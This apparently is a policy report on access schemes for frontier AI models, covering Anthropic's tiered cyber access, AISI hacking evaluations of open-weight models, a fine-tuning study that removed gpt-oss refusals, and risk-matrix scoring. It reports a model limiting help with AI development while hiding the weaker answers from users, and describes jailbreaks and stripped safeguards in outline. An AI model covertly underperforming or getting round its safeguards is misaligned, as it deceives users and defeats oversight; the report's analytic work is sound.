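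Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the same division. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2. The security route has had three tiers since October, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
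|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test a system, including writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks to test critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

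These tiers classify users and their work, much as NTI's scheme for biological tools does at each risk level. All three tiers use the same model, and Anthropic relaxes only its cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester with the highest clearance still can't use the model for restricted biology.

### How well the safeguards hold

Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, but found none. Another outside group sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, some of them disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and it complied with none. However, in a brief initial test, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak on longer tasks. The system card describes breaking the cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

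The American export order that shut both models down came three days after the launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, adds that Fable produced an exploit in one case. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the order on Anthropic's response to the problems.

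The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department thought highly of the old safeguards, which another part had treated as grounds for a shutdown.

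A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 5% chance of getting at least one answer in five attempts and a 63% chance in 100. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether the company notices repeated attempts and closes the account. Anthropic accepts that some jailbreaks will get through and aims to make them narrow or expensive, and to catch them quickly. That is why it began keeping customers' data for 30 days.

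Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, including its account of what others found. But Amazon's researchers found a flaw, and Anthropic fixed it in every copy of Fable in under three weeks, which no developer of an open-weight model can do.

### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic said at launch that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions on average. That average can be low even if the safeguards heavily restrict a small group. If 4% of sessions came from biologists and every one of those sessions fell back to the weaker model, the average could still be below 5%, but biologists would get no benefit from Fable.

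Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Making the classifiers more precise first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By August, Anthropic had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and educational questions, but Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

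The classifier that ended the June shutdown also hindered programmers by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. With Fable 5.1, the cyber safeguards later intervened about 60% less often per session in Anthropic's coding tool. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Since they are the same model, the five-point gap roughly measures how much the remaining safeguards hinder legitimate work.

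Businesses that had relied on Anthropic to keep none of their data also had to accept the 30-day retention rule. Anthropic has since developed a system that lets them store the data on cloud machines they control. Until that system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers avoid retention.

### Two access schemes applied to Mythos and Fable

Toh and Jain sort AI systems into three tiers of access by capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the system's field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. A system belongs in the highest tier that any of these criteria indicates. Mythos belongs in Tier 3, the strictest, on capability alone, so limiting it to vetted organisations follows their scheme. Fable has the same capability, so it belongs in Tier 3 too. It can also work for long periods with little supervision, which pushes it towards Tier 3 on their autonomy scale.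 Offering Fable for general use doesn't lower its tier, because Toh and Jain don't let a system's purpose override the tier its capability requires. Good safeguards can earn it the widest access its tier permits, but Tier 3 permits no access for the general public.

The scheme would therefore have kept Fable from everyone outside vetted organisations, including users in the 95% of sessions that never triggered a safeguard. It would also have prevented the Amazon incident. Taking the maximum tier across areas of use makes sense for published weights, which a developer can only release whole. But a host can offer a model's coding skills while at least partly withholding its hacking skills. For a guarded model, it would be better to assign a tier to each area of use, so that Fable's biology could be in Tier 3 while its help with spreadsheets was open to all.

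*Beyond the Binary* comes closer to what Anthropic did. It ties openness to demonstrated safety, so access can widen as the evidence improves. For models too dangerous to publish, it suggests sandboxes where researchers can work with a model without ever holding the weights. Mythos access works much like this, and Anthropic can withdraw it from someone who breaks the rules.

But *Beyond the Binary* leaves government AI safety institutes and other experts to decide how much safety a developer must demonstrate. The June dispute shows how judgments can differ without a set threshold. Anthropic thought thousands of hours of testing were enough, but three days later the government thought one narrow jailbreak was too much. Anthropic replied that such a standard would halt nearly all new releases by any company. According to Poireault, Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and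 others on a draft standard for grading the severity of jailbreaks. A release rule could use those grades if someone other than the developers decides which are acceptable.

### Who chooses the defenders

Restricting a model gives its developer power over everyone who needs it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI was also vetting security researchers for access to its models. A bank with access can find its security flaws before attackers do, while a smaller competitor has to wait. Many of the first partners were among the world's largest technology companies.

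Access also depends on nationality. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only American organisations could use it, and the US government helps review applications for the Specialized tier. A hospital in Kenya may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, but it has much less influence over who gets the tool to repair that software.

A developer can also use safeguards to protect its competitive position. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Fable 5 system card announced that the model would limit its help with developing frontier AI models without telling users they were getting worse answers. Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within 48 hours after an angry reaction. It may have had a safety reason for the limits, but they would most obviously have hurt its rivals.

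The damage to defence could be large. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By then it had given access to about 200, at most one for every thousand in that estimate.

Part of the reply is that more access wouldn't have produced proportionately more security. By June, Mythos Preview was finding flaws faster than people could check, report and repair them. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations which warned that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders for the same reason. Giving everyone the model would have helped attackers immediately, while volunteers who maintain open-source software would have received more reports with no more time to act on them. It made sense to start with the people who could fix the most widely used code. Anthropic estimated that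 a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people.

Access has also widened. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, individual researchers can now apply for the Defense tier, and in August the company offered another $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source maintainers. The early restriction therefore looks more like a head start than a permanent privilege. Open-weight models that follow within months also limit how long such a privilege could last.

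The reply doesn't justify leaving the choice to the developer. Toh and Jain, who want public bodies to run the tiers, admit that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that giving vetted researchers access only partly reduces this concentration. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be best suited to run large security projects like Glasswing in the long term, and it supports a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. These measures might not help a small firm that is refused access, but a right of appeal to someone outside the company would. At present, a rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

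## GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as open-weight cases

When a developer restricts a model like Mythos, defenders get a head start only until someone releases an open-weight model with similar abilities. In July 2026, AISI estimated the length of that head start by comparing two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models.

### A lag of 4 to 7 months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test to match each open model with the closed model that performed about as well, then compares their release dates.

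One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or finding a flaw in a program. AISI rated 18 tasks as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The other was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A model has to complete 32 steps in sequence without human help, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. The researchers averaged each model's progress over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

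| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 narrow tasks | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| 32-step attack | V4-Pro | None tested; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. The gap in hacking seems similar to the general gap between open and closed models, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put at 4 to 8 months, using outside data.

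The range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. V4-Pro did well on short tasks but did worse on the long attack than a seven-month-old closed model that had never been among the best at hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. The network results are also hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain such a long plan.

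The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The results apply only to hacking, and they don't show whether open-weight models would catch up as quickly with Mythos, which had made a much larger jump in April.

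### What a run costs

AISI also compared running costs, using each developer's advertised prices. The cost per task covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open model | Cost of a 100-million-token attack | Same attack with the closed model | Cost per narrow task | Same tasks with the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | About $85 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 | $15.17 |
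| V4-Pro | $1.19 | About $85 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 | $12.50 |

An attacker could buy about 71 long runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. For the long attack, that advantage is smaller than it looks, because a model that keeps stalling at the same step gains little from more attempts. On the easier tasks that V4-Pro can do reliably, it costs about one forty-fifth as much, so someone who wants to scan thousands of programs for simple flaws might well prefer it to a more capable model.

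These costs are estimates. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, whose computing costs may differ from the developers' prices.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights soon afterwards. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model jointly (CAISI, 2026). On average, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times.

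Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. In 41 tasks based on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run any code it chose, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so they were comparing potency, not what ordinary customers could get.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. Kimi K3 solved some long hacking scenarios of a kind that closed models first solved in early 2026, but the best closed models were still more reliable.

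Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
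| Small company with antivirus on every machine; the attacker starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; reached step 20 of 23 on average | Completed 2 of 10; reached step 19 on average |
| Similar company with stricter security; the attacker starts outside | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

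One extra success in ten attempts could easily be luck, so the results support "comparable" but not "better". Closed frontier models have also improved since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the third network in every run they finished.

Kimi K3.1 Pro became available as a service about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were released within weeks. The lag has therefore stayed about the same, but the open-weight models that arrive after it are more capable. The security teams that got Mythos Preview in April had about seven months to use it before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

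### Measuring access once weights are public

Once anyone can download a model, the most useful measures of its accessibility are the hardware and skill it requires, the companies that host it, and the price they charge.

Kimi K3 shows how much hardware can limit access. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. Solaiman and colleagues suggest adding about 20% for the memory a model uses while running, which brings the total to 3,360 gigabytes, or 24 chips with 141 gigabytes each. At the early-2025 price they give, $32,000 per chip, the chips would cost $768,000, excluding servers. DeepSeek v3, one of the best open models then, needed eight such chips. Storing each parameter less precisely would reduce the cost, perhaps with some loss of quality.

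Running a model takes less skill than it used to, because free software and ready-made chat interfaces handle much of the work, for malicious users as well as honest ones. Users can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) states that thousands of published models have already had their safeguards disabled.

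Customers of a hosting company don't need their own chips or the skill to set them up, and if one host refuses them, they can try another. The most lenient host therefore largely determines how accessible the model is. Moonshot has some influence over hosts because its licence requires certain businesses that offer Kimi K3 as a service to have a separate agreement with the company, though organisations that run the model only for themselves don't need one.

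The price of a successful attack should include the failed attempts. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's December tests cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 per success on the first network, where three in ten attempts worked, and $420 on the second, where one in ten did. Even $420 is far less than the $768,000 for hardware.

A hazard scale could record both the lowest price of using the model at all and the lowest price of using it where nobody checks the customer. A large difference would mean controls on hosting could still do some good. If the two prices were nearly equal, because the model ran on a laptop or a careless host offered it to anyone, such controls would achieve much less.

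### Extractable capability and the gpt-oss study

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro more or less as released, so it did not measure their extractable capability. In 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the extractable capability of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it. People now download that model more than 3 million times a month.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the usual tests are flawed because they measure how often the released version of a model refuses dangerous requests, and a determined attacker would change that version first. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained private versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible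 in biology and hacking.

The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The modified version scored higher than the human experts' baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so its score on the written questions does not mean it could guide someone through the practical work.

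The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking performance. The released model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Its main problems were wasting time, mishandling tools and giving up too soon, and training on security puzzles didn't fix these general weaknesses. It could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and neither could o3, OpenAI's leading closed model in the comparison.

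The modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, and OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so an outside replication would have been more convincing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with more training data or better tools might do better.

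One result from Casper and colleagues casts doubt on filtering training data as a way to protect open weights. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets used for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without that cut. In other work that Casper and colleagues cite, filtering greatly reduced dangerous biological knowledge. They suggest that removing material on entire scientific fields works better than removing niche topics. Halving the datasets may have left too much biology in them.

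Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Tse and colleagues now call the test necessary and want auditors to have full access to the weights. DeepSeek's December policy does not include it.

The need for such tests has grown since 2025. GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability came from further training alone, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* likewise describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. Most attackers could not afford to do what these companies did, but the gpt-oss results are no longer a safe basis for assuming that further training adds little to a model's hacking ability.

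### The marginal risk argument

A model's dangerous capabilities do not by themselves show that publishing it increases danger. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that the right measure is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a baseline. The paper applies this measure to deliberate misuse, and its baseline includes both closed models and older technology such as web search.

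*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its method in six steps. The table applies them to attacks that use Kimi K3.1 Pro against small companies.

| Step | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | An attacker with limited hacking skill breaks into a small company's network |
| Assess the existing risk | Skilled criminals already do this, and Kimi K3 could sometimes complete an easier attack |
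| Assess the existing defences | Antivirus software, prompt updates and accounts with limited permissions |
| Show what the release adds | The model sometimes got past these defences without human help |
| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | It failed on the well-secured network, so good security helps, but many small companies don't have it |
| State the uncertainties | The tests had few attempts and no active defenders |

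On this evidence, the marginal risk of Kimi K3.1 Pro looks substantial, though nobody has measured how many more attacks it causes. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse in 2024 and found that most earlier studies had not shown how much risk open models added. That criticism was fair then, but it is weaker for hacking now that government testers compare open and closed models on the same attacks.

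The argument also depends on what counts as already available. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse biology questions, to set an upper limit on what an attacker might get by tricking o3. If o3's safeguards worked well, attackers could get less than that, and the comparison understated how much gpt-oss added. AISI has found weaknesses in every guarded model it has tested, but for some kinds of request its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. As closed models become better guarded, an equally capable open model adds more risk.

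Wallace and colleagues compared a specially trained version of gpt-oss with other open models that had no such training. This made gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did, because an attacker could have improved the other models too. A fair estimate of marginal risk has to compare the capability an attacker could extract from each model.

### Research, privacy and defence

Kapoor and colleagues point out that scientists need a fixed copy of a model to repeat an experiment, and that companies regularly retire closed models. Some studies also need models without safety filters, for example to simulate how people abuse each other online. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. But weights alone don't let a researcher trace a model's bias to its source. That also requires the training data, which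 developers of open-weight models rarely publish.

A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines for privacy also knows that no supplier can change the model. Hedlin notes that open models are often cheaper. But an organisation that can't spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on chips must use a smaller model or send its data to a host. A limit that applied only to the largest and most capable models might therefore have little effect on many of these users.

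Defenders can use an open model to test their own security without anyone's permission. A small company that can't get Mythos could run GLM-5.2 against a copy of its network for about $46. There is less evidence on defensive use than on attacks. AISI measured how far models could break into networks, but not how many flaws defenders found and repaired with them. Kapoor and colleagues call for more research to confirm the benefits of open models as well as the risks.

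### When small increments add up

OpenAI's researchers judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small. But like Bengio and colleagues, they were concerned that small increases in risk could add up, and they wanted developers to consider absolute risk too.

Modest advances in the hacking ability of open-weight models added up quickly in 2026. On the hacking test The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average in June, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 in July. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which could sometimes complete attacks on better-protected networks. Moonshot could have defended Kimi K3 as a modest advance on GLM-5.2 that was still far behind the best closed models, but the total change from what anyone could download in May was large.

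A developer could argue that withholding its model would achieve very little. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 13 June, and Moonshot had promised the weights of the more capable Kimi K3 by 27 July. If Z.AI had withheld its model, attackers would have waited about six weeks for a better one. This is a good argument for one company among several, but a poor one for a government that can set the same limit for all the developers in its country, because they could no longer use each other's releases to justify their own.

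## What the schemes share, and four models ranked by different rules

Drug laws, chemical laws and AI schemes all deal in some way with danger, access and benefit, but they combine them differently.

| Scheme | What counts as danger | Access | How benefit enters | Combining rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug schedules | Potential for abuse, dependence, safety in medical use | Mainly an output | As a gate: accepted medical use | Three findings, without weights | DEA and health department, or Congress |
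| British drug harms study | 16 harms to users and others | Input, through how widely people use a drug | Left out | Weighted average | Panel of experts |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxicity and closeness to a weapon | Both | Large-scale peaceful use favours a lighter schedule | Judgement, without weights | Member states |
| EU explosives precursors | The chemical and its concentration | Output | Weighed in setting limits and granting licences | Fixed limits | EU legislators, and member states for licences |
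| Global Risk Index | Capabilities open to misuse | Input | Left out | Composite of two scores, by an unpublished rule | RAND Europe and CLTR |
| NTI managed access | Capabilities open to misuse | Output | A legitimate project can earn access | Table of risk levels and forms of access | Developer |
| Toh and Jain | Capability, autonomy, consequences of failure | Output | Cannot lower the tier | Highest tier on any criterion | Public bodies |
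| Concordia AI and Z.AI | Harm from the model and altered copies, against what society can absorb | Both | Considered but not scored | One overall judgement against red lines | Developer |
| DeepSeek | Capability compared with other models, and closeness to red lines | Output | Considered but not scored | Level in each risk area, then a red-line analysis | Developer's ethics committee |
| EU AI Act | Computing power, capabilities and impact | Input, through registered users | Lighter duties for open-source models outside the systemic-risk class | Threshold, or the Commission's judgement | European Commission |

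Only the British study publishes numerical weights for its criteria. The laws set fixed limits or leave the trade-off to officials, and most of the AI schemes rely on someone's overall judgement.

Benefit gets the least consistent treatment, and none of the AI schemes gives it a score.

### Four releases scored from 1 to 5

The choice of rule for combining potency and access matters a great deal, as four releases from 2026 and earlier show. The scores below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these models on a common scale. Potency runs from 1, for a model that adds almost nothing to a web search, to 5, for one at the frontier in mid-2026. For access, 1 means a service for vetted organisations, 3 means a public service with safeguards, and 5 means weights anyone can download.

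| Release | Potency | Access | Potency × access | Tenfold harm, twofold users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5 | 1 | 5 | 200,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 800,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 320,000 |
| A small, old open-weight model | 1 | 5 | 5 | 320 |

Mythos Preview and Fable get the same potency score because they are in the same class and the potency score doesn't account for safeguards. If an evaluator multiplies potency by accessibility, GLM-5.2 ranks first, and Mythos Preview ties with a model that can do almost nothing dangerous.

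The last column assumes instead that each step in potency means ten times the harm and each step in access means twice as many users:

value = 10^potency × 2^access

For Mythos Preview this gives 10⁵ × 2¹, or 200,000. Fable now comes first, and Mythos Preview rates as 625 times as dangerous as the small model it had tied with. The results differ only because we changed the assumption about how much each step on the 1-to-5 scales counts, and the models' scores on those scales are the same as before.

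The order also depends on scores that are open to dispute. GLM-5.2's potency could reasonably be scored 3, because it did well on AISI's short hacking tasks but stalled about a third of the way through the long simulated attack. Access can also change if someone steals a restricted model or a government shuts down a public one.

| Change | Multiplied scores | Tenfold harm, twofold users |
|---|---|---|
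| GLM-5.2's potency is 3 | It ties with Fable at 15 | It falls to 32,000, below Mythos Preview |
| Criminals widely obtain Mythos accounts, so its access is 3 | Mythos Preview ties with Fable at 15 | Mythos Preview ties with Fable at 800,000 |
| Thieves publish Mythos's weights, so its access is 5 | Mythos Preview leads with 25 | Mythos Preview leads with 3,200,000 |
| Fable goes offline, so its access is at most 1 | Fable falls to 5 or less | Fable falls to 200,000 or less, and GLM-5.2 leads |

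If its weights leaked, Mythos Preview would rank first under both rules. Its low rank therefore depends entirely on Anthropic's security and vetting, which an evaluator would have to keep checking.

The American export order took Fable offline in June, but it affected Mythos Preview's users unevenly. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it. A single access score for Mythos Preview would have hidden that difference.

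If a model that nobody can use gets an access score of 0, multiplying by that score gives 0 however dangerous the model is. But a stolen copy of a switched-off model would still be dangerous. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes this problem with multiplying by 0 for risk scores in general.

### Why multiplied ranks mislead

Scores from 1 to 5 usually form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without measuring the distance between them. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal. The runner in second place hasn't taken twice as long as the winner, so multiplying places would be meaningless. Multiplying potency by access makes the same mistake, because it treats a potency of 5 as five times a potency of 1, when the real difference in harm might be a factor of 10,000.

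If every step on both scales multiplies the real quantity by the same amount, an evaluator should add the ranks. For example, 100 times 1,000 is 10² times 10³, and adding the exponents gives 10⁵. Krisper notes that ISO 26262, a car safety standard, adds three logarithmic ranks this way. For the four releases, addition gives 6, 8, 9 and 6, so GLM-5.2 still scores highest. But if an access step only doubles the users while a potency step multiplies harm by ten, an access step should count for about 0.3 of a potency step. The totals are then 5.3, 5.9, 5.5 and 2.5, and Fable scores highest, as it did in the last column of the first set of scores.

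The best-known critique concerns risk matrices, grids that combine a rating for how often something happens with a rating for how bad it is. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, as multiplication did with Mythos Preview and the small model, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

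Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, the small leak would probably rate as medium risk and the large one as high, because a single ounce seems negligible. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

Matrices do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe hazards tend to happen less often. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65. The matrix rates it medium because its frequency is high, but its risk, which is frequency times severity, is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 has a frequency of 0.4. The matrix rates it low because neither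 is high, but its risk is 0.14, more than twice as large. Following this matrix could be worse than choosing at random.

AI developers produce a similar pattern when they restrict their most potent models, and the two most potent of the four releases are the least accessible. A matrix of potency and access is therefore likely to be least reliable when comparing a restricted frontier model with a weaker downloadable one, which is the comparison that matters most.

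It is less clear how often this goes wrong in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but the matrix still separated medium risks from low ones correctly, although the low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The reversal Cox described appeared only when they added invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that a matrix should inform a decision but not determine it.

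That is sensible advice for AI as well, but regulators and companies still use such scores. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets developers express risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. Nvidia multiplies ranks in its own risk process, which Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe:

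risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The result runs from 1 to 64. Severity depends only on how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, so a permanent, instant injury gets the same severity score whether it affects one person or a million. A sample entry gives disinformation a risk of 49 before safeguards and 5 afterwards. No combination of the listed scores can produce 49, because none of the possible factors is a multiple of 7. The entry is only a template, but a reader could easily mistake 49 for a careful measurement.

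Simkin and colleagues say that the exact size of each score means little and that the scores are meant for comparing risks. Cox's criticism undermines such comparisons. An outside review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave this formula 0% for how precisely its method was defined, because it was unclear how anyone arrived at its input scores.

Nvidia also sorts whole models into five categories before it scores their hazards. A model gets the highest category that its intended use, capabilities or autonomy indicates. A frontier model goes into category 5 and needs approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's ethics committee. Using the highest category is safer than multiplying scores, but it can't rank the most capable models against each other. Adding access as a criterion wouldn't help, because each of the four releases has a 5 for either potency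 or access, so they would all tie.

### Three ways of counting benefit

Benefit can change the order again. Suppose we score how much legitimate use people would lose if access narrowed, giving Mythos Preview 3, Fable 4, GLM-5.2 4 and the small model 1. The small model scores lowest because newer downloadable models can replace it. These scores, like the others, are illustrative.

A gate puts anything without enough benefit in the strictest tier. If a model needs a benefit score of at least 2 to pass, the small model fails and is controlled more strictly than the other three, although it is the least dangerous. The United States did much the same when it put cannabis in a stricter schedule than fentanyl. A government could avoid this by applying the gate only to models with a potency of 4 or more. The small model would then be exempt and the other three would pass, so the order would not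 change. The gate would affect only potent models with little benefit.

Subtracting benefit from danger looks more balanced, but someone has to decide how much danger one point of benefit offsets. Starting from the multiplied scores:

| Danger offset by each point of benefit | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | −10 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

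At a rate of 1, the useless small model ranks above Mythos Preview. At a rate of 5, which gives danger and benefit the same maximum of 25, the small model ties with GLM-5.2 for first place. It ranks this high because it has little benefit to subtract, and nothing about either model justifies the tie.

Subtraction makes more sense when both sides are measured in the same unit. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from established risk management, "globally at least equivalent", under which an added risk may be acceptable if risk elsewhere falls by at least as much. If defenders used GLM-5.2 to prevent 300 break-ins and attackers used it to carry out 200, the net effect would be 100 fewer break-ins. No one has such figures, and even with them the calculation would leave out who suffers the 200 break-ins and benefits such as privacy and cheaper research.

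The remaining option is to rank models on danger alone and judge benefit separately. Benefit then influences the controls but doesn't change the order, whichever danger rule the evaluator chose. Fable is useful to programmers, which is a reason to keep a public service with safeguards. Mythos Preview is useful to security teams, which is a reason to give them a less restricted version. GLM-5.2 is a harder case, because a hospital can run it on its own machines only if someone hands over the weights.

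A separate judgement is less tidy than a formula, and two officials could reach different answers. But they would at least have to explain their reasons, whereas with a formula the same disagreement can go unnoticed in the choice of conversion rate. A separate judgement also leaves room for a red line, which isn't possible when benefit is subtracted from danger, because a large enough benefit could offset any danger.

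### Expected harm and the 2023 framework

Multiplying numbers is legitimate when they measure real quantities. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss tiers based on expected harm, which combines a harm's likelihood and size. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

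Under this approach, a risk manager traces the steps from a model's capabilities to a harm, including what attackers can do and how likely they are to get past the safeguards. Access affects the probability of harm, so it doesn't need its own score. The result determines the model's tier, such as acceptable, risky, dangerous or unacceptable, and each tier has responses fixed in advance.

With invented figures for one year, the four releases might look like this:

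| Release | Chance of a serious misuse | Damage if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Fable 5 | 2% | $10 billion | $200 million |
| GLM-5.2 | 15% | $1 billion | $150 million |
| Small model | 15% | $1 million | $150,000 |

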